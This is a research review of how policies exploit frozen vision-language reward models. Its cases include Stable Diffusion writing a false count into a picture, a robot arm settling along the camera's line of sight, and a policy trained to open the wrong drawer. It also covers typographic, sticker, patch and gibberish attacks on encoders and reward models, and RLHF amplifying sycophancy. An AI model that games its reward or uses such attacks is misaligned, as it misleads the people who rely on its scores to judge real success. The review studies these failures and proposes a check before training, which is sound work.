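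The fine-tuned models gave high similarity scores to all four kinds of altered pair. About 98% of the matches CLIP accepted in Crafter had been correct, so a model can do very well on held-out recordings and still fail when the detail that determines a match is changed.

Not every altered pair is clearly a failure, though. If the agent does two things and the shortened instruction asks for only the first, the agent has arguably done what it was told. Pixl2R, one of the reward models, receives only the latest frame, so it cannot detect the order of events. The most worrying result is the one for recordings with a missing step, because an agent can produce such a recording by stopping early.

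### Written words and small pixel changes

Text in an image can mislead CLIP-type encoders. Iranmanesh and Liu (2026), in *Not What You Asked For*, trace the discovery to Gabriel Goh and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that CLIP classifies an object as whatever is handwritten on its label. Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, collected 1,162 photos of objects beside a sticky note with an unrelated word, such as a clock beside the word "taxi". They then checked whether each photo was more similar to the object's name or to the word on the note.

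Across 99 encoders, the notes lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points compared with the same photos when the writing was covered. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, the CLIP baseline in *VLM-AR3L*, fell from 99% to 40%, and a version of SigLIP fell from 99% to 81%. One architecture scored from 68% to 92% depending on its training data. Larger notes lowered accuracy more. Some models that answer in words were just as vulnerable. A small LLaVA model fell from 98% to 58%, although GPT-4o fell only from 99% to 97%.

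This error probably arises because reading helps the encoder match images to captions during training. A photo of a shop sign often has the shop's name in its caption, so an encoder that reads the sign finds the caption more easily. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025) cites the hypothesis that some neurons respond to a concept whether it is pictured or written. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) identifies the attention heads that carry information about written words and suppresses them. This improved classification of attacked images by up to 46.9% and reduced accuracy on general images by at most 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reports substantial gains from a similar intervention, including for models that answer in words.

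Pixel-level attacks need no recognizable content. An image at a common CLIP input size, 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, contains 150,528 numbers. If changing any one of them by a single brightness step out of 255 moves the similarity by 0.000001, then changing all of them by one step in whichever direction raises the score adds about 0.15, far more than the gap between an open and a closed drawer in the earlier example. If the directions are random, the effects mostly cancel and the typical change is about 0.0004, which is why ordinary camera noise doesn't produce the error. Real encoders aren't this linear, but attackers can use the encoder's weights to calculate which way to push each pixel, and because the encoder is frozen, they can take as long as they like.

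### Reachable images

An image is reachable if the policy can get from the starting state to a state in which the camera records that image. Which images are reachable depends on the robot's body, the objects around it, the camera and the length of an episode, but not on the encoder.

The kneeling humanoid can produce only a tiny fraction of all possible images. A few dozen numbers describe the robot's position, while the image contains 150,528. When the robot moves an arm, geometry and lighting determine how thousands of pixels change together, so it can't brighten one pixel and darken the next. Someone editing the image file could surely make a picture of a standing robot score highly for "kneeling", but that would not show that the robot could do the same by moving.

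An image generator is different because it outputs the image itself. A generator trained to raise a frozen encoder's score could reach nearly any image, including those with patterns that mean nothing to a person.

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, ran an experiment of this kind with text, using reinforcement learning to train a language model against a frozen reward model that scores written answers. A fixed substitution swapped each token, or word fragment, in the language model's output for another, so the reward model received readable answers as gibberish. The training used only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

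GPT-5's answers scored an average of 17.48. Random strings of tokens averaged −3.42 and never outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. After training, gibberish from two versions of the attack averaged 33.64 and 43.78, and beat the GPT-5 answers 97.6% and 100% of the time.

So a policy can exploit a reward model only if some error scores at least as high as doing the task, the policy can produce an image (or here a text) that triggers the error, and it searches enough to find it. The reward model's errors existed before the experiment began. The substitution made gibberish reachable for the language model, and training found errors that random sampling could not. Most robots have much less control over their images than a language model has over its text, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often robot policies will find such errors.

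The same conditions help to sort the errors of image encoders.

| Error | How a policy could trigger it |
| --- | --- |
| Pixel pattern | By setting pixels individually, which an image generator can do and a robot cannot |
| Ignored negation | By doing the forbidden thing, if the designers put a negation in the prompt |
| Reversed order of frames | By performing the movement backward, which is possible for a walk but not for a fall |
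| Swapped steps | By doing the later step first, where the environment allows it |
| Missing step | By stopping early |
| Confused pose or position | By settling into an easier pose or leaving the object in the wrong place |
| Written word | By bringing the word into view, if it is somewhere within reach |

Some errors also take much more search to find than others. A robot learning to kneel passes through crouches and squats, so it will soon encounter any error in how such poses are scored. A pixel pattern that requires thousands of exact values is almost impossible to find by trial and error unless partial versions of it also raise the score.

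### Stickers and printed patches

A robot may not need to control pixels, because objects in a room can fool these models too. Iranmanesh and Liu tested this with a simulated household robot that had to fetch an object and put it somewhere. The robot's usual detector doesn't respond to writing, so they added a frozen CLIP model that could overrule it. They then placed stickers bearing the name of the requested object around the home. Of 1,199 episodes, they analyzed the 59 in which they could clearly attribute a failure to the stickers rather than the robot's own limitations, and the attack succeeded in 40 of them. In some, the robot picked up the wrong object and delivered it.

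Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, agree that pixel-level noise is often impractical against physical robots, since an attacker usually can't edit the camera image. They designed patches that an attacker could print and place in the camera's view. They used the encoder's weights to optimize each patch to push the image's embedding away from its normal value. In simulation, the robot models failed far more often with the patches in view.

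These experiments show that the errors persist across changes of angle and distance. But people placed the stickers and computed the patches, and the robots got no reward for the errors. Raising a similarity reward would also take a different kind of patch, because it must move the embedding toward the goal sentence, whereas pushing the embedding away from its normal value is enough to make a robot fail. A robot arm is very unlikely to produce such a pattern by rearranging blocks.

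The objection is much stronger for writing, because many of the places where robots work already contain words. Suppose a kitchen robot has to put a can labeled "soup" in a basket. The robot might raise its reward by holding the label up to the camera. Since larger notes did more damage in Westerhoff and colleagues' photos, each centimeter closer might raise the score a little, which would make the exploit easy to learn. Moving the robot to a workshop with no labels would remove the exploit without changing the encoder.

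Agents that operate phones and computers can put almost any text on the screen. Baumli and colleagues rewarded an agent for screens that matched "Screenshot of [app] on Android". An agent with a keyboard could try to earn that reward by typing the app's name into a search box instead of opening the app.

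## Recorded cases of policies exploiting the reward

An image generator has exploited its reward in a way much like typing an app's name instead of opening the app. Robots and game-playing agents have also earned high scores without doing their tasks. The sign of exploitation is a score that rises during training while the true outcome stays flat or gets worse. A low success rate alone is not enough evidence, because agents often simply fail to learn.

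### Writing the answer into the picture

In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) trained Stable Diffusion, a model that makes pictures from written prompts by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. They treated each step as an action and the finished picture as the end of an episode, so the generator is the policy and receives one reward per picture.

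The reward came from LLaVA, a VLM that outputs text. The program prompted LLaVA to say what was happening in the picture, then measured how close the answer was in meaning to the image prompt. LLaVA, the question and the scoring formula stayed fixed. Training with this reward worked well for prompts such as "a dolphin riding a bike", which the generator had never depicted successfully before.

The generator failed on prompts that specified a number of animals. When prompted for six turtles, it drew eight and put the words "sixx ttutttas" above them. LLaVA presumably read the writing and reported six turtles. Anyone can check the actual number by counting the animals in the image.

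Like the sticky notes, this case shows that written words can mislead the encoder. Here, the generator learned to produce the text during training, without anyone placing a word in the scene, probably because a rough spelling was easier for it to learn than drawing exactly six animals. This is a clear case of exploitation, although one example does not show how common it was.

Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons. LLaVA may recognize simple cartoons more easily, or cartoons may be the usual way to show animals doing human things. The prompts didn't ask for photographs, so the change was not a failure.

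### Garbled text and garish colors

Unrequested writing has also appeared in pictures from much stronger generators. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained FLUX.2-dev on a combination of rewards from frozen models. One reward came from a preference model, a VLM fine-tuned on about five million human votes between pairs of pictures. The others came from Qwen3.6-27B, an off-the-shelf VLM that answered yes-or-no questions about whether each picture followed its prompt.

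They then examined 205 failures of their best model from this stage and found two recurring problems. The generator sometimes added unrequested garbled text, such as strings of letters on a napkin, and sometimes replaced a requested drawing style with photorealism. One prompt asked for the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's book illustrator, but the result looked more like a photograph.

The letters on the napkin probably have a different cause from the turtle caption. They don't spell anything in the prompt, and Ban and colleagues attribute them to the preference reward. Perhaps pictures with lettering tended to win votes, and the preference model learned to score lettering highly whether or not it was legible. That would be an error in what the model had learned about people's tastes.

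There is good evidence that the generator exploited the preference reward. When Ban and colleagues trained on that reward alone, it kept rising while picture quality leveled off and then fell. Even the best saved version beat the original generator in only 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash. With PickScore, a public preference model made by fine-tuning CLIP, the figure was 46.1%.

The model with the garbled text still beat the original overall, winning 64.2% of the comparisons, and its rating in blind voting on the Arena leaderboard rose from 1133 to 1190. A policy can therefore exploit a reward on some prompts while improving on most others, and an average would hide the exploitation. These results come from one training run per setup. A second generator, Ideogram-4, showed no clear exploitation under a similar combination of rewards, but Ban and colleagues had added a reward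 for legible text because training was damaging the model's ability to render it.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the image generator Janus-Pro on several fixed rewards, mostly one at a time. The closest to CLIP was HPS, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on human preferences. Training on HPS made the colors unnaturally vivid. The HPS score rose, but the pictures scored clearly lower on other models' tests of whether they showed the right objects in the right arrangement. Soon after 1,200 training steps, the scores began to collapse. HPS had apparently learned that people like colorful pictures, and the generator made them much more colorful than people like. The generator thus exploited an inaccurate reward, although other models, rather than people, measured the decline.

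Hong and colleagues also found deformed objects under every reward they tried, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To see whether the rewards penalized these deformities, they collected 202 pairs of pictures, each with one normal and one deformed picture for the same prompt. HPS gave the normal picture the higher score in 108 pairs, hardly better than chance. A predictor of visual appeal built on CLIP embeddings did so in only 84. An object detector, which they also used as a reward, gave both pictures the same score in 143.

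The deformities are weaker evidence of exploitation than the colors. Because the rewards were inaccurate about deformities, the generator may merely have failed to learn to avoid the ones it was already producing before training. The test of pairs does not show that training made the problem worse, and on a separate benchmark, ratings for realism rose under every reward. With HPS, they rose from 0.36 to 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1.

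### A robot arm lined up with the camera

A robot arm has much less control over its images than an image generator does. Even so, a 2025 student project at Stanford University found that policies could score high without succeeding at FetchReach, a very simple task in which a simulated arm has to move its gripper to a red target.

The reward model was Gemma 3 27B, an off-the-shelf VLM. The program showed it an image from one camera and asked for a number. Because the model answered in text, this was a judgment reward. The weights and prompt stayed fixed throughout training, as did the camera at first. The simulator supplied the true distance between the gripper and the target.

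Before training a policy, the students compared Gemma's scores with how close the gripper really was. The correlation was 0.6 when the gripper's position varied across the picture, but −0.2 when it varied toward or away from the camera, so the scores contained almost no useful information about depth. For random positions, the correlation was 0.1.

They then trained a policy on these scores and tested it on 100 random targets. More than 80% of the gripper's final positions lay in a narrow corridor along the camera's line of sight through the target. Only 7% of episodes ended close enough to the target to count as successes.

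The main problem was a missing viewpoint, as with OpenAI's robot hand in 2017. A gripper well in front of the target can appear to touch it. A person shown the same picture might do better by using shadows or the gripper's apparent size, but would also find depth the hardest direction to judge.

The students call this systematic reward hacking. The policy did earn high scores while failing the task, but the corridor of final positions alone doesn't show that it had found a position that Gemma overrated. If the score depended only on where the gripper appeared in the picture, every point along the line of sight would earn the same reward as the target. The reward would then favor none of these points, and the policy's final positions would be scattered along that line, much as the students found. Comparing Gemma's scores at the final positions with its score when the gripper is exactly on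 the target would distinguish this from active exploitation. Higher scores at the final positions would mean that the reward favors staying away from the target, while equal scores would mean that the policy has simply not learned about depth.

### What a second camera angle changed

The students then used two camera views, although they describe this as randomizing the camera's position. During training, half of the simulations running in parallel showed Gemma a front view, and the other half showed a side view.

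A gripper that hangs in front of the target looks correctly placed from the front but not from the side. The policy has to get the height, sideways position and depth right to score well in both groups of simulations. The corridor disappeared, and the success rate rose from 7% to 41%. The gripper ended within 0.12 units of the target in 95% of episodes, but success required it to be within 0.05.

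The same VLM supplied the reward in both experiments, so this is good evidence that the single view caused much of the failure. It can't have been the only cause, because 41% is still poor for a task that a standard learning algorithm solved with FetchReach's ordinary reward. The correlation of 0.6 for sideways movement also suggests that Gemma's scores were too rough to guide the last few centimeters. Each training run took about 35 hours, so the students could do only a few.

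They expect the remedy to fail in many other settings, and this seems right. A second angle helps when the first one hides something. Luo and colleagues used the simulator's state to measure a different error, in which a robot opens the wrong drawer. A second angle would not fix this, because the error does not depend on the viewing angle.

### A nut that never reached the peg

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest robot case in which the score rose without any success. In Assemble-Nut, a simulated tabletop task from Meta-World, a robot arm has to pick up a nut and place it on a peg. The reward model was Qwen3-VL-8B, with no further training and a fixed prompt. At every step, it received the instruction and frames from the episode so far, and output 1 for a completed task or 0 for an incomplete one. The simulator recorded whether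 the nut was really on the peg.

At each step, the agent could choose between an action from the policy it was learning and one from a second policy trained to imitate demonstrations. Even so, across five training runs with different random seeds, the VLM reward rose while true success stayed at zero.

The VLM's answers on recorded demonstrations help explain this. Gumbsch and colleagues cut three successful demonstrations into clips of increasing length and compared the VLM's answers with the true labels. The table shows how often the VLM reported success.

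| Clip | Model answered "success" |
| --- | --- |
| Nut not yet on the peg | 5.3% |
| Nut on the peg | 0.6% |

The model almost never recognized success. It rewarded 5.3% of unfinished clips, nearly nine times the rate for finished ones. At these rates, a policy would earn about 5 points for 100 steps with the nut off the peg and about 0.6 for 100 steps with the nut in place. It could earn more by finding the unfinished positions that the model rewarded most often, so an agent that maximized this reward perfectly would probably avoid finishing the task.

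The model's success judgments were wrong in both directions. In one example, it marked the task as successful while the robot was still picking up the nut, a mistake an attentive person would not make. The policy also exploited the reward, since it learned to collect more of it and all of the increase came from failures.

Gumbsch and colleagues designed the experiment to make the effect easy to see. They asked the VLM for a verdict at every step, which lets a policy collect reward from many small mistakes but would be impractical on a physical robot. In their main experiments, the VLM gave one verdict at the end of each episode. Policies trained this way, with the same model and ordinary prompts, sometimes succeeded at some Meta-World tasks, though much less often than policies trained on the true reward.

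The problem remained when the model gave a single verdict. In another simulated task, moving a can into a bin, the model labeled every finished clip as finished, but it also gave that label to 26.1% of the unfinished ones, and the resulting policy performed poorly. When a physical arm had to put a lid on a pot, frequent false positives again led to a weak policy. After about 100 episodes, its success rate was about 20% lower than that of a policy trained with a prompt that Gumbsch and colleagues had improved beforehand.

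The can and lid results are harder to classify because a low success rate is consistent with both exploitation and slow learning from a noisy reward. If false positives consistently occur in the same situations, a policy can learn to bring those situations about. False positives scattered across many kinds of failure mostly make good and bad attempts harder to tell apart, so the policy learns slowly without exploiting the reward.

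### Rewards for falling off a cliff

Huang and colleagues found false positives over large areas of a game. They had already fine-tuned their encoders on expert play.

Each agent followed a list of written instructions, with 97 for the whole of Montezuma's Revenge. At each step, a frozen encoder measured the similarity between the agent's recent play and the current instruction, and the agent received this value as a reward in addition to the game's own rare rewards. Once the similarity rewards for an instruction totaled 2.0, the program moved on to the next one. An agent could therefore reach the next instruction by accumulating small rewards, without carrying out the current one.

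In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to take a key and leave the room. Huang and colleagues mapped where it received rewards and found them spread widely, including at places where the character fell off a cliff. They don't trace the cause, though a falling figure may look like one climbing down a ladder. There were only about 300 fine-tuning examples for this game, so the safest description is that the rewards were inaccurate.

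A reward for falling is a false positive, but it doesn't prove that the agent fell to get the reward, because unskilled players of this game fall constantly. The agents also tended to repeat easy actions that earned reward, such as moving in a particular direction, and to neglect harder ones that needed good timing, which is better evidence of exploitation.

The study's best-known comparison is between these agents and one that received only DEIR's bonus for seeing new things. Each agent's score combines its success rates on the individual subtasks, as recorded by the game engine. Agents rewarded by Pixl2R, which evaluates a single frame, scored 49% lower than the DEIR agent, and those rewarded by ELLM-, which evaluates a stretch of play, scored 41% lower. Both figures are averages over three games, and the results for each game are more informative.

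| Reward added to the game's own | Montezuma's Revenge | Minigrid | Crafter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.151 | 24.9 | 16.8 |
| DEIR | 0.174 | 55.5 | 19.7 |
| Pixl2R | 0.142 | 12.4 | 9.4 |
| ELLM- | 0.150 | 19.4 | 10.8 |
| Pixl2R and DEIR | 0.176 | 17.3 | 10.4 |
| ELLM- and DEIR | 0.178 | 30.9 | 11.8 |

The first row is the fairer baseline for judging harm, because the DEIR agent had extra help. In Minigrid and Crafter, agents did worse with the similarity rewards than with no added reward. Adding similarity rewards to DEIR also lowered its scores considerably. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the most vivid example of a false positive occurred, the similarity rewards made little difference either way.

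Exploitation can't explain all of the low scores in the other two games. In Minigrid, the encoder often failed to reward agents that had reached the goal. In Crafter, the instructions were part of the problem, because a fixed list of steps leading to a diamond doesn't cover what to do when zombies attack. The low scores show that the rewards were bad for learning, but not that the agents exploited them.

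### Adding errors on purpose

To separate false negatives from false positives, Huang and colleagues replaced the encoder with a program that read the true state of the game, then added errors deliberately. In one version, they produced false negatives by removing a percentage of the rewards for real subgoals. In the other, they produced false positives by giving a one-time reward of 0.1, a tenth of the subgoal reward, in the same percentage of irrelevant states. The false positives did more harm than the false negatives.

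However, the same percentage can produce different amounts of error. If a game has 10 subgoals worth 1 point each and 1,000 irrelevant states, then at 10% the first version removes 1 point and the second adds 10. The comparison is therefore not evidence that a false positive is worse than a false negative of equal size. It is arguably still realistic, because most moments in a game have nothing to do with the current instruction, which gives a real encoder many more opportunities to reward the wrong thing than to miss the right one.

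A second experiment used three rooms of Montezuma's Revenge. Every agent in the table below received a novelty bonus, this time from a method called RND, and most also received simulated rewards for following instructions. Success meant leaving through the right door. The figures are averages over five runs.

| Simulated instruction reward | Success rate |
| --- | --- |
| None | 100% |
| Accurate | 100% |
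| Small rewards for merely coming near a target position | 73.3% |
| Rewards for instructions in any order | 16.7% |

Accurate rewards helped agents learn faster than the novelty bonus alone. Rewards for approaching the target positions led agents into dead ends, including off cliffs. The agents that could follow instructions in any order did worst. They fixated on the last instruction, "walk left to the door", and stayed near the start without first getting the key.

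The agents exploited the reward even though completing every instruction would still have earned the most. A policy that has never completed the full task can get stuck exploiting an error that earns less reward than the task would. Because the researchers wrote these errors themselves, the experiment measures how agents respond to false positives, not how often encoders produce them. The mistake about order is realistic, though, since the fine-tuned encoders also gave high scores to recordings with their steps swapped.

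### Few cases with plain CLIP

None of these robots or game agents exploited plain CLIP similarity. Gemma and Qwen produced text answers, and Huang and colleagues had fine-tuned their encoders. HPS and PickScore are based on CLIP, but they were also trained further and were used to reward image generators. There seem to be few published cases of a robot or game agent exploiting CLIP as OpenAI or others released it. The closest is probably the Minecraft agent that could stare at a portal from a distance, but its reward model, MineCLIP, was also adapted.

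Some agents trained with CLIP rewards learn too little to exploit anything. The Stanford students also tried an off-the-shelf CLIP model on Minigrid, where the agent had to reach a green square on a small grid. They used VLM-RM's goal-baseline regularization. CLIP gave its highest score when the agent was on the green square, but the scores everywhere else were nearly the same, between about 0.53 and 0.58, so the agent got almost no indication of which way to go. It moved at random and never learned the task.

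*FuRL* (2024) describes a similar difficulty with LIV, an embedding model for robots, and calls its similarity rewards "fuzzy". During one example attempt, LIV's similarity scores poorly reflected how close the robot was to its goal. This inaccuracy makes learning harder, but it is not a case of a policy exploiting an error in the reward.

The successful CLIP agents are only somewhat more reassuring. The humanoid actually knelt, and the true reward of Baumli and colleagues' agents rose along with their CLIP reward, but both studies used fairly simple goals. The short list of recorded exploits is therefore weak evidence that plain CLIP is hard to exploit, especially since some of the agents trained on it could not find a green square.

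## How training amplifies a scoring error

In experiments published in October 2026, Luo and colleagues found a kind of exploitation that can't be detected by measuring success rate alone. Their policies got better at the task and also became more likely to perform it on the wrong object. Success rate does reveal simpler failures, such as a robot arm that never puts the nut on the peg, because the rate is then zero.

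### Opening the wrong drawer

The main task was to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. Luo and colleagues began with a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into robot movements. After learning from demonstrations, it succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts. In another 14.1%, it failed to open the middle drawer far enough but pulled the upper one out by more than 20 mm.

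They then trained this policy with reinforcement learning for 5,040 attempts. The reward was the probability of success that frozen Robometer estimated from eight frames of each attempt and the instruction "open the middle drawer". They trained a comparison group the same way, but with a ground-truth reward, which was how far the middle drawer was open in the simulator. The table shows the average change in each outcome, in percentage points, over the same 512 test attempts.

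| Reward | Training runs | Success | Wrong drawer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robometer | 5 | +10.2 | +10.9 |
| Robometer with its published training recipe | 3 | +5.7 | +11.1 |
| RoboReward-8B | 3 | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Ground truth | 5 | +13.9 | +1.6 |

This is strong evidence that the reward caused the extra errors, because the policy, the task and the training method were the same in every row. Luo and colleagues also repeated the Robometer and ground-truth training three more times each. Across all eight runs per reward, wrong-drawer failures rose by at least 7.4 points with Robometer and by at most 4.1 points with the ground truth.

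The published recipe rewards predicted progress at every step and treats the task as finished once the predicted probability of success passes 60%. In related drawer experiments, 89% of wrong-drawer failures passed this cutoff, compared with 73% of real successes.

The errors also appeared on a physical robot. Luo and colleagues built a full-size copy of the simulated cabinet and ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials per condition. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of trials, the Robometer-trained policies in 24.2%, and those trained on the ground truth in 10.0%. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the ground truth. The 14.2-point gap in wrong-drawer failures between the Robometer and ground-truth policies has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the difference is fairly certain, though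 its size is not.

Robometer seems to recognize that the robot is opening a drawer but not which drawer the instruction means. When Luo and colleagues rescored stored attempts with the instruction "open the top drawer", attempts that opened the middle drawer still averaged higher (.75) than those that opened the top one (.60). With "pick up the cup", every kind of attempt scored close to zero. Robometer's training included videos paired with the wrong instruction, but Liang and colleagues drew those videos from different tasks across the whole dataset, so probably few of them showed the right action on a neighboring object.

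Training with Robometer doesn't always have this effect. Liang and colleagues found that it taught a policy on a physical robot to avoid moving the wrong object. A reward model can therefore discourage an error in one scene and encourage it in another. Luo and colleagues offer an explanation of when each happens.

### Why both outcomes become more common

Write τ for one attempt, π₀(τ) for the probability that the initial policy produces it, and r(τ) for its score. Suppose that training finds the policy π that maximizes

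E_π[r] − β KL(π‖π₀)

The first term is the policy's average score. The second is a penalty for leaving the initial policy, measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(τ) log[π(τ)/π₀(τ)]

This is zero when the two policies produce every attempt equally often, and it grows as they move apart. The number β sets the size of the penalty, so a smaller β means stronger optimization. The best policy is then

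π\*(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(r(τ)/β) / Z

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) derives this formula for language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof for whole sequences of states. To see why it holds, solve it for the score:

r(τ) = β log[π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)] + β log Z

Putting this into the quantity to be maximized turns it into

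β log Z − β KL(π‖π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when π equals π\*, so π\* is the best choice.

Training of this kind therefore multiplies the probability of each attempt by exp(r/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Robometer's scores for the initial policy's attempts averaged .64 for successes, .61 for wrong-drawer failures and .32 overall, which implies an average of about .18 for other failures. If, for simplicity, every attempt receives the average score for its outcome and β = 1, the multipliers are 1.90 for successes, 1.84 for wrong-drawer failures and 1.20 for other failures. The table shows the resulting percentages.

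| Outcome | Mean score | Initial policy | β = 1 | β = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success | .64 | 17.2 | 23.2 | 29.7 |
| Wrong drawer | .61 | 14.1 | 18.4 | 23.0 |
| Other failure | .18 | 68.7 | 58.4 | 47.3 |

Training makes both high-scoring outcomes more common and the third less common. This happens even though Robometer, on average, scored success slightly higher than the wrong drawer.

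When optimization is weak, β is large and exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β. An outcome's share then changes by a factor of about

1 + (its mean score − the overall mean score)/β

so it grows if its mean score is above average. Wrong-drawer failures were .29 above. As training continues the average itself rises, and in this simplified example the wrong drawer keeps gaining until the average reaches .61. By then it accounts for about 37% of attempts. Only after that does the small advantage of success start to reduce it.

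Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, had already applied the same rule to language models that agree with a user's false belief. They found that on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts containing such a belief, reward models scored agreeing answers higher on average than correcting ones. They then had a language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. With more answers to choose from, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the rest. Luo and colleagues tested the rule with full reinforcement learning.

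To compare more closely with the drawer results, they reweighted each of the 512 initial attempts by its own score, choosing β so that the average score rose by as much as it had in training. With Robometer, reweighting raised success by 9.7 points and wrong-drawer failures by 7.2. The measured increases over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. With the ground-truth reward, reweighting raised success by 14.3 points and lowered wrong-drawer failures by 2.5, while the measured changes were increases of 14.5 and 1.9.

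The match is good but not exact, for at least two reasons. Reweighting can only make existing behavior more or less common, while real training also creates new behavior. The training method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also doesn't maximize this exact quantity. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) notes that the standard PPO objective includes a KL term at each step and that an explicit penalty often changes little compared with stopping early. But PPO itself limits how far the policy moves from its previous version, whereas the formula measures distance from the initial policy.

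### What accuracy and success rates leave out

Someone checking Robometer before training would probably have trusted it. A common measure of accuracy is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives .5 and a perfect judge gets 1. Robometer's AUROC on the initial policy's attempts was .850, but it fell to .539 when the failures were limited to those with the wrong drawer.

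The overall figure is a weighted average. Of the 424 failures, 72 involved the wrong drawer, and against the other 352 Robometer's AUROC was .914:

(72/424) × .539 + (352/424) × .914 = .850

The overall AUROC would still have been about .76 if every wrong-drawer failure had outscored every success, because the 352 easy failures make Robometer look accurate. The easy failures also pull down the average score, which is why wrong-drawer failures score so far above it. A policy that mostly fails in obvious ways therefore makes the reward model look better, while leaving more failures that training can turn into wrong-drawer openings.

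The success rate doesn't reveal the problem either, because successes and wrong-drawer failures both replace the same easy failures. In a second study, with a different cabinet layout and a policy previously trained on learned rewards, Luo and colleagues compared individual attempts before and after training. Of the attempts that had failed in other ways, 302 became successes and 189 became wrong-drawer failures. Only 45 successes became wrong-drawer failures. Anyone recording only success or failure would have seen steady improvement. A person watching the videos would have noticed the wrong drawer, but learned rewards are meant to spare people from watching thousands of videos.

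More encouragingly, Lee and colleagues, who built RoboReward, found a correlation of .83 between a reward model's accuracy on held-out videos and the success rate of policies trained with it. They compared several versions of the model on three simulated tasks. Their finding is compatible with the drawer results, where success also rose. But they measured how often policies succeeded, so their comparison couldn't show whether the remaining failures had changed from harmless ones to wrong-object ones.

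In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 methods for judging robot behavior, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) argue that accuracy on a fixed set of recordings overstates how useful a reward is for training, because training pushes the policy toward the reward's errors. When they wrote, robotics researchers had barely measured this effect. They suggest rescoring a trained policy with a panel of judges that it never trained on and checking how much of the improvement the panel confirms. The result would depend heavily on which judges are chosen. RoboReward-8B gave the initial policy's successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, .95, so it would have given high scores to many of the errors that training with Robometer made more common.

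### Predictions made before training

The rule needs only the initial policy's attempts, so Luo and colleagues could test it on a second task before training anything. The robot had to put a bright red target cube on a wooden block, with another cube nearby as a decoy. The decoy was either blue or nearly the same red as the target. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, and Robometer tended to give higher scores when the robot stacked the cube in the second of the two positions.

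Luo and colleagues made a prediction for each of three arrangements and then trained three policies on each arrangement. The last column of the table shows the percentage of attempts in which the robot stacked the decoy, before and after training.

| Target's position | Decoy | Mean score, target stacked | Mean score, decoy stacked | Predicted growth | Decoy stacks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
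| First | Near-red | .55 | .67 | Yes | 20 → 69 |
| Second | Near-red | .73 | .52 | No | 18 → 0 |
| First | Near-red or blue | .67 | about .45 | No | 18 → 0 |

All three predictions were right. Training with Robometer made the error more common in one arrangement, while training with the ground-truth reward eliminated it there. In the other two arrangements, training with Robometer raised success to 88% and 84%. The only difference between the first two rows is that the cubes have swapped places; the frozen reward model and the instruction are the same. Whether a policy exploits a frozen reward can therefore depend on where the objects are.

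The predictions required a judgment about what to compare. In the second arrangement, decoy stacks scored .52, well above the average of .34 for all attempts, so the rule from the drawer task would have wrongly predicted that they would become more common. Luo and colleagues instead compared decoy stacks with target stacks, because the policy was effectively choosing between two positions. Strong training might explain the result equally well. Once nearly every attempt ends in a stack, the overall average is close to the average for stacks, and only the higher-scoring kind of stack can keep becoming more common. Either way, anyone applying the rule to a new task has to decide which attempts a failure would replace.

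### When success falls

If the wrong outcome has the highest scores, strong optimization makes it replace successes as well. For the drawer policy that had previously trained on learned rewards, Robometer's average score was .70 for wrong-drawer failures and .63 for successes. By the exponential formula, again ignoring the spread of scores within each outcome, the ratio of wrong-drawer failures to successes grows by a factor of exp(0.07/β), which is only 1.07 when β = 1 but 33 when β = 0.02.

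Luo and colleagues observed this in a more restricted experiment. They froze the diffusion policy and trained only a small selector, which chose one of 24 fixed sequences of starting noise. In one run, Robometer's average score rose from .30 to .79, while successes fell from 12 of 64 attempts to 4 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. Training the selector on the ground truth produced 54 successes, so the 24 sequences could produce plenty of good behavior.

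There were so few choices that they could estimate each sequence's score and outcomes and calculate the formula's predictions. Across 26 combinations of training run and task setting, the predicted and measured changes had a rank correlation of .89 for wrong-object failures and .79 for success. They again set β from each run's rise in score, so this tests whether the formula predicts the outcomes for a given rise, not whether it predicts the size of that rise.

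### A check before training

These results suggest a cheap test, which Luo and colleagues describe in four steps:

1. Run the initial policy once, for 120 to 512 attempts in their studies.
2. Label each attempt as a success, a wrong-object failure or another failure.
3. Score all the attempts with the reward model.
4. Compare the average score of the wrong-object failures with that of the attempts they could replace. If it is higher, expect training to make them more common.

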